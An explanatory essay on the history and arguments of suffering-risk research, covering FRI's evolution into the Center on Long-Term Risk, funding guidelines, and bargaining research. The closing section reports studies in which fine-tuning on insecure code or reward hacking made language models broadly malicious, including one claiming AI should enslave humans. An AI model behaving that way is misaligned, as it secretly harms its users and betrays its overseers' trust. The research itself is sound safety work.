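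### Which work does more good

The exchange-rate test shows at most whether preventing extinction is good or bad, not whether reducing s-risks does more good for the same effort. Althaus says this about his version, which must be combined with how tractable and neglected each kind of work is.

Suppose again that the future, if there is one, contains 100 units of happiness and one of suffering. For someone with an exchange rate of 10, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. Eliminating all the suffering while keeping the happiness would be worth 10, ignoring the chance that humanity dies out anyway. So s-risk work has to remove 9% of expected suffering to do as much good as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. The figure is about 32% at an exchange rate of 3, as in the first survey, and only 1% at 50. Gloor has said that reducing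 suffering becomes the priority in practice at an exchange rate of very roughly 100 between extreme suffering and extreme happiness.

Someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 would instead ask why they should work on s-risks rather than on ordinary suffering. Gloor answers that the worst futures are far worse than the present. If there were a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, and a 10% chance of astronomical suffering across space, reducing the second chance from 10% to 9% would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into a paradise.

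For everyone else, Althaus and Gloor have to show that s-risks are unusually easy to reduce. They argue that creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires so much to go right that avoiding a class of terrible outcomes is arguably easier. They therefore recommend "worst-case AI safety", which aims first to make the worst failures less likely. One later proposal is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", a harmless goal added to its real ones, so that anyone who wants to threaten the AI will target that goal instead.

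But people who work to prevent extinction are also trying to avoid a class of terrible outcomes rather than achieve one specific outcome. DiGiovanni gives a better comparison, at least for AI. Making it very unlikely that an AI escapes human control may require solving the whole alignment problem, whereas preventing the worst suffering may require only rough influence over the AI's goals and how it handles conflict.

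Althaus and Gloor argue that s-risks are likely because there are many routes to them, but this may also make the total risk harder to reduce. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, completely blocking one would reduce the total only from about 18% to 17%. It is therefore important to find a precaution that works against many routes at once.

It isn't clear that anyone has found a way to reduce these risks. Gloor admitted in 2023 that he and others began working on s-risks because these would be so terrible, not because they saw a way to prevent them. Prevention requires predicting what happens a step *after* people build very powerful AI, and he thought there were only the "brittlest of reasons" to believe this can work. His best hope was that an agent keeps pursuing its goals in many different circumstances, so that shaping the goals of the first powerful AIs would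 have lasting and somewhat predictable effects. He thought alignment researchers were in the best position to shape those goals, though possibly not yet.

DiGiovanni similarly hopes to influence which "persistent state" the world enters, meaning a condition that lasts a very long time once it begins. One would then have to predict only the near-term events that lead to that state, but would still have to know which states are more likely to end in astronomical suffering.

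Well-meant efforts could also backfire. Sotala and Gloor worry about AIs with almost the right values, because a small mistake in an AI that cares about suffering might make it maximise suffering. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of it as possible. Better alignment might make some s-risks more likely by turning complete failures into near misses, and could also give a sadistic dictator a more obedient tool. Even persuading people to care about more kinds of minds might lead them to create more of those minds, some of them miserable.

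These problems also weaken the argument from neglectedness. In 2016 FRI was the only organisation whose main focus was s-risks (others have joined since), so Althaus and Gloor expected that cheap and effective interventions remained. That is a reasonable guess for a new field, but a field can also be neglected because little can be done. DiGiovanni also points out that the solutions may not be neglected even if the topic is. For instance, reducing political polarisation might reduce s-risks, and plenty of people already work on that for other reasons.

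These arguments make a decent case for research into whether s-risks can be reduced, which is also Althaus and Gloor's first recommendation, but a much weaker case for any particular intervention.

### Working with people who disagree

Althaus and Gloor also try to persuade people who aren't sure which moral view is right. They suggest a "moral parliament", in which each view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible you find it. If you have 30% confidence in suffering-focused ethics, it gets 30 of the 100 seats. Hardly any delegate would vote for astronomical suffering, so reducing it should be easy to support. But it would get only a share of your resources, because the other 70 delegates may care more about survival.

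Uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction. If humanity survives, wiser descendants can work out what matters and act on it. Althaus and Gloor accept this "option value" as a reason for people like themselves to welcome some work against extinction.

The option of letting our descendants call off a bad future is probably a weak reason to reduce extinction risk. Descendants wise enough to do that would probably not have created a very bad future, and a hostile AI wouldn't give them the choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, even though the argument might have helped their case. In a model where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, they found that option value added only 0.07.

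None of this would reassure the person with an exchange rate of 1,000, who may still think that preventing extinction does harm. Althaus and Gloor nevertheless tell such people not to oppose efforts to prevent extinction. Other people's values differ and often have some legitimacy, and everyone who cares about the far future does better by cooperating than by leaving it to people who don't care. DiGiovanni gives the example of two groups that lobby governments, one for space exploration and one against it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted money they could have spent on making space settlement safer. In a 2021 reply, DiGiovanni adds that any attempt to *increase* the risk of extinction could cause lesser catastrophes and discredit the effort to reduce suffering.

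Gloor points out that the same problem arises between people with identical values. Suppose two altruists both consider creating happiness a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but one of them reads new arguments and becomes more pessimistic about the future. If disagreement justified sabotage, each would have to undermine the other's work. He proposes instead that people who care about the long-term future put together a joint set of projects that makes AI alignment more likely to succeed and also reduces s-risks overall. For this to be fair, the people working to prevent extinction have to do their part, for example by preferring measures that don't make the worst futures more likely.

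## How effective altruists took up the idea, and how FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk

Althaus and Gloor wanted to ally with people working to prevent extinction, but those people hardly reacted at first. In October 2016, a LessWrong post linking to the essay drew four comments. The idea reached a larger audience in 2017, when Max Daniel of FRI spoke about it at EA Global in Boston, the effective altruism movement's main conference.

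In the text of the talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Daniel warned against concluding that we should prevent s-risks first just because they are the worst risks. The worst risk might also be extremely unlikely or impossible to prevent. Daniel therefore argued separately that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about AI already expect.

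That argument is too hasty, because two outcomes can depend on the same technology and still differ greatly in probability. Most s-risk scenarios also require artificial minds that can suffer and a reason to create huge numbers of them. Daniel argued more convincingly that the two risks need different work. If every superintelligent AI shut itself down after 1,000 years, that would do little to prevent extinction but would prevent suffering that lasts longer.

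Kaj Sotala posted the talk on LessWrong on 20 June 2017. One reader called it the most important thing they had read there in a long time and asked why everyone shouldn't switch to working on s-risks, which might be more than a million times worse than extinction. Another was surprised that anyone found the idea new. A third guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps ten times less effective. If those guesses are right, an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as extinction for work on s-risks to do as much good as work on extinction.

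### A serious problem, but rarely the first priority

Daniel predicted that some effective altruists would work on preventing extinction and others on s-risks. Tobias Baumann went further in an introduction to s-risks he wrote in August 2017, urging people who want to help others as effectively as possible to consider making s-risks a top priority. The introduction is now on the Center for Reducing Suffering's site. Baumann also wrote an FAQ on the subject.

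Since then, many effective altruists have accepted that s-risks matter, but few have put them first. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good, published a profile of the problem, *S-risks*, in September 2022. The profile puts the number of people working on s-risks at fewer than 50 worldwide and rates such work "sometimes recommended", because 80,000 Hours knew of fewer good opportunities there than in its top problems. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 80,000 Hours also classed s-risks that year as a "potential highest priority area", meaning that they might rank among the top problems if someone examined them more thoroughly.

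S-risks haven't moved up in priority since. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed them as an "emerging priority", alongside space governance and the moral status of digital minds, but listed losing control of AI as a "core problem". It had tagged eleven items with the topic of s-risks since 2018, nine of them podcast episodes.

FRI also stopped being the only organisation with this focus. The EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* says that Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020. According to LessWrong, CRS and CLR are the two organisations in the movement that mainly research how to prevent s-risks.

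### The 2019 guidelines

The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote in its review of 2019 that people working on extinction risks and people working on s-risks had collaborated little until 2018. The foundation had asked others in the movement for feedback and, in response, shifted from public moral advocacy towards research. In 2019 it also worked with Nick Beckstead on two guidelines for writing about the far future. Beckstead was then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of the movement.

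Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, including Althaus and Gloor, wrote the foundation's guidelines, *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (2019). They worried that a reader might try to cause human extinction if they combined three beliefs: that the future will probably be bad on balance, that one should maximise expected value even against common sense and everyone else's wishes, and that one should act on one's ideas literally. Effective altruism encourages people to take ideas seriously, and the foundation already argued against acting alone, so it decided to spread less pessimism.

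In their guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without dwelling on how bad the future could be overall. They asked anyone who wanted to discuss that to include some of the best arguments against their own position. This applied to scholarly publications, talks and personal blogs. But they also told writers not to lie or distort their views, and to choose honesty wherever it conflicted with cooperation.

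In them, Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds. The best case for working on s-risks therefore rests on fairly strong moral assumptions or on neglectedness. "Very positive" is a stronger claim than Althaus and Gloor's concession in 2016 that expected happiness was larger than expected suffering.

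In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked people who write about extinction to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still end up with a badly flawed future, perhaps one with a great deal of suffering. His short reading list included the 2016 essay, which had four comments. Some of the movement's most influential people and organizations endorsed the guidelines, including Bostrom, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy.

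Still, the two sides made different concessions, since Beckstead asked optimists to mention outcomes they already thought were terrible, while Vollmer and colleagues asked pessimists to cite arguments against their own values.

Knutsson, who had worked at FRI, criticised the arrangement in October 2019. He thought it wrong for organisations to coordinate privately on which moral ideas people should write about, especially when those people included university researchers like him. He quoted a message in which Stefan Torges, the foundation's co-director, accepted that they would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, Torges wrote, they could comment on important content at 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Torges also asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted.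 Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter.

That paper argues that classical utilitarianism could also require killing everyone, if happier beings took our place. Knutsson therefore doubted that fear of violence was the whole reason for discouraging pessimism in particular. This is a fair point about the theories, but the practical danger may not be equal. Replacing humanity with happier beings requires the means to create them, while a person who thinks the future is bad might settle for destruction.

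Knutsson's most serious suspicion concerned a grant of $1 million over two years that Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation in July 2019, with Beckstead as one of two grant investigators. Knutsson asked whether the grant was partly meant to silence pessimistic views. He had gathered from a conversation with a manager at the foundation that it might not have received the grant without the guidelines. Open Philanthropy told him it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant, and Torges declined to answer his questions.

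Public documents support Knutsson's claim that the grant and the guidelines were related. Open Philanthropy wrote that it felt "ambivalent" about the foundation's work to date, and that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. The foundation cited the grant as an example of the interest from major funders that it expected the guidelines to bring. These documents don't show that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition or asked anyone to keep quiet, but they don't rule it out either. Knutsson also believes that the foundation softened its text after he criticised a version from July, which he could no longer access.

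The foundation later admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. It planned to review their effects at the end of 2020, but the Center on Long-Term Risk postponed the review by a few months.

### From volunteers to a London charity

FRI started in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. The foundation that ran it had many other projects, including ballot initiatives, one of which led Zurich to raise its annual spending on development aid from $3 million to $8 million.

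By 2019 the foundation had narrowed its mission to s-risks. It moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, hoping to attract staff and work more closely with researchers there and in Oxford. At the end of that year it published a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, whose main author was the statistician Jesse Clifton. The agenda focuses on conflicts between powerful AI systems and describes threats against altruistic values as possibly one of the largest sources of expected suffering.

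FRI took its new name on 6 March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name seemed confusing and grandiose for such a small group, and that "institute" is a protected term in the UK. Staff and community members brainstormed more than 600 possible replacements. They left out "suffering" because academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. They put it in the tagline and mission statement instead.

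CLR grew quickly at first. Its planned budget rose from $994,000 for 2020 to $1.83 million for 2021, and it expected its staff to grow from the equivalent of about seven full-time people to almost 14. It became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021. In 2023, a funding shortfall forced it to cut its budget significantly.

Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director, but Taylor left in August. The Effective Altruism Foundation ceased operations the same year. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that staff departures had forced it to put off much of its community building, and asked donors for $400,000.

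The language has changed too. On its *About us* page in 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes its goal as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI. It gives reducing involuntary suffering as its main ethical concern but doesn't use the term "s-risk" there, though it still does in its updates for supporters.

### Bargaining without disaster

Two research programmes remained by 2026. One is about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off than it would have been by default. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer wrote a paper on SPIs for a workshop in 2020. Surrogate goals, mentioned earlier, are one way to bring about an SPI.

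Suppose two AIs are dividing ten units of resources. Each can either insist on seven or offer an equal split. If both offer to split, they get five each. If only one insists, it gets seven and the other gets three. If both insist, they go to war and each loses ten. Now suppose they agree in advance that, whenever both insist, they will accept a wasteful settlement worth one unit to each instead of fighting. They can agree to this without agreeing on what a fair split would be. If they otherwise bargain exactly as before, each is 11 units better off in the cases that would have led to war, and the other outcomes stay the same.

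The AIs may not act "exactly as before", because the agreement makes insisting less risky. Without it, an AI that insists gains two units if the other offers to split and loses 13 if the other also insists, so insisting is worthwhile only if the chance that the other insists is below 2/15, or about 13%. With the agreement, the possible loss shrinks to two units, and insisting is worthwhile up to a chance of 50%. If both AIs adjust until neither can gain by changing its odds of insisting, each insists half the time and expects four units, compared with about 4.7 before. In that case, the agreement still prevents the war but leaves both AIs worse off.

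This incentive to demand more is one of three obstacles that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has described. The others are an agent's wish to signal that it is aggressive and the problem of choosing one SPI when several are possible. CLR also studies when these obstacles can be overcome.

CLR published a new agenda on SPIs in April 2026, after a workshop on how AI companies could make SPIs more likely to be used. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), one part tests whether current models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule SPIs out. Another clarifies the game theory, and a third tries to automate some of the research, starting with a benchmark of how well models understand SPIs. Progress has been slow because few people work on this, so CLR ran a four-week online course in August to find more people.

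This programme comes directly from the extortion route in the 2016 essay. If a ruthless AI would otherwise carry out a threat to create suffering minds, an SPI would replace that outcome with a harmless one. The programme is also the clearest case of the original argument leading to a specific proposal, although nobody knows whether powerful AIs would adopt it.

### Malicious models

CLR's other programme studies the personalities that language models acquire in training. It grew largely out of work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious much more broadly.

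In the original experiment, published in February 2025 with CLR's collaboration, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the bad code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its users.

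CLR researchers later found that examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, can have the same effect. In another case study, emergent misalignment appeared even though the training data contained no misaligned behaviour.

They also led work on a countermeasure, inoculation prompting. During training, the researchers add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, such as an order to write insecure code, and they remove it afterwards. The instruction can account for the behaviour, so training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. Anthropic found that this prevented reward hacking from making a model broadly misaligned.

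The 2026 results are more complicated. One CLR publication warns that conditionalisation can confound such experiments. A model may associate what it learned with the training prompt, so the behaviour fades when the prompt is removed, regardless of what the prompt said. Another recommends against inoculating everything and reports a more selective method that keeps more of the desired traits and narrows the "backdoors" through which bad behaviour can return.

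In mid-2026, CLR decided to concentrate this programme on malevolent personas. It considers them especially worrying because an AI with the goal of hurting others might create suffering on purpose, which would be terrible if the AI were powerful. The experiments are a long way from showing this kind of goal, since a chatbot that gives vile answers to some questions doesn't necessarily have a lasting aim of causing harm.

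The 2016 essay has no corresponding route. Daniel told the audience in Boston that evil intent accounted for "only a tiny part" of what they should worry about, and that people were very unlikely to create an AI whose ultimate goal was suffering. By the end of 2019 the foundation considered sadism and other kinds of malevolence very important, though its agenda didn't cover them. Althaus and Baumann wrote about malevolent people in positions of power in early 2020, and CLR made malevolence its second focus for 2021, including the question of how an AI might come to have suffering as a goal. Althaus, who co-wrote the 2016 essay, thus helped add the missing route years before anyone had observed emergent misalignment.

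Much of the original essay was about AIs that cause suffering as a by-product. CLR supports some independent work on s-risks, but neither of its two main programmes is aimed at this problem. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has taken up another of the essay's subjects, the settlement of space. In late 2026 CRS had about three full-time staff and was trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. Vinding, one of its two founders, had left earlier that year to do independent research, as he writes in *About*.
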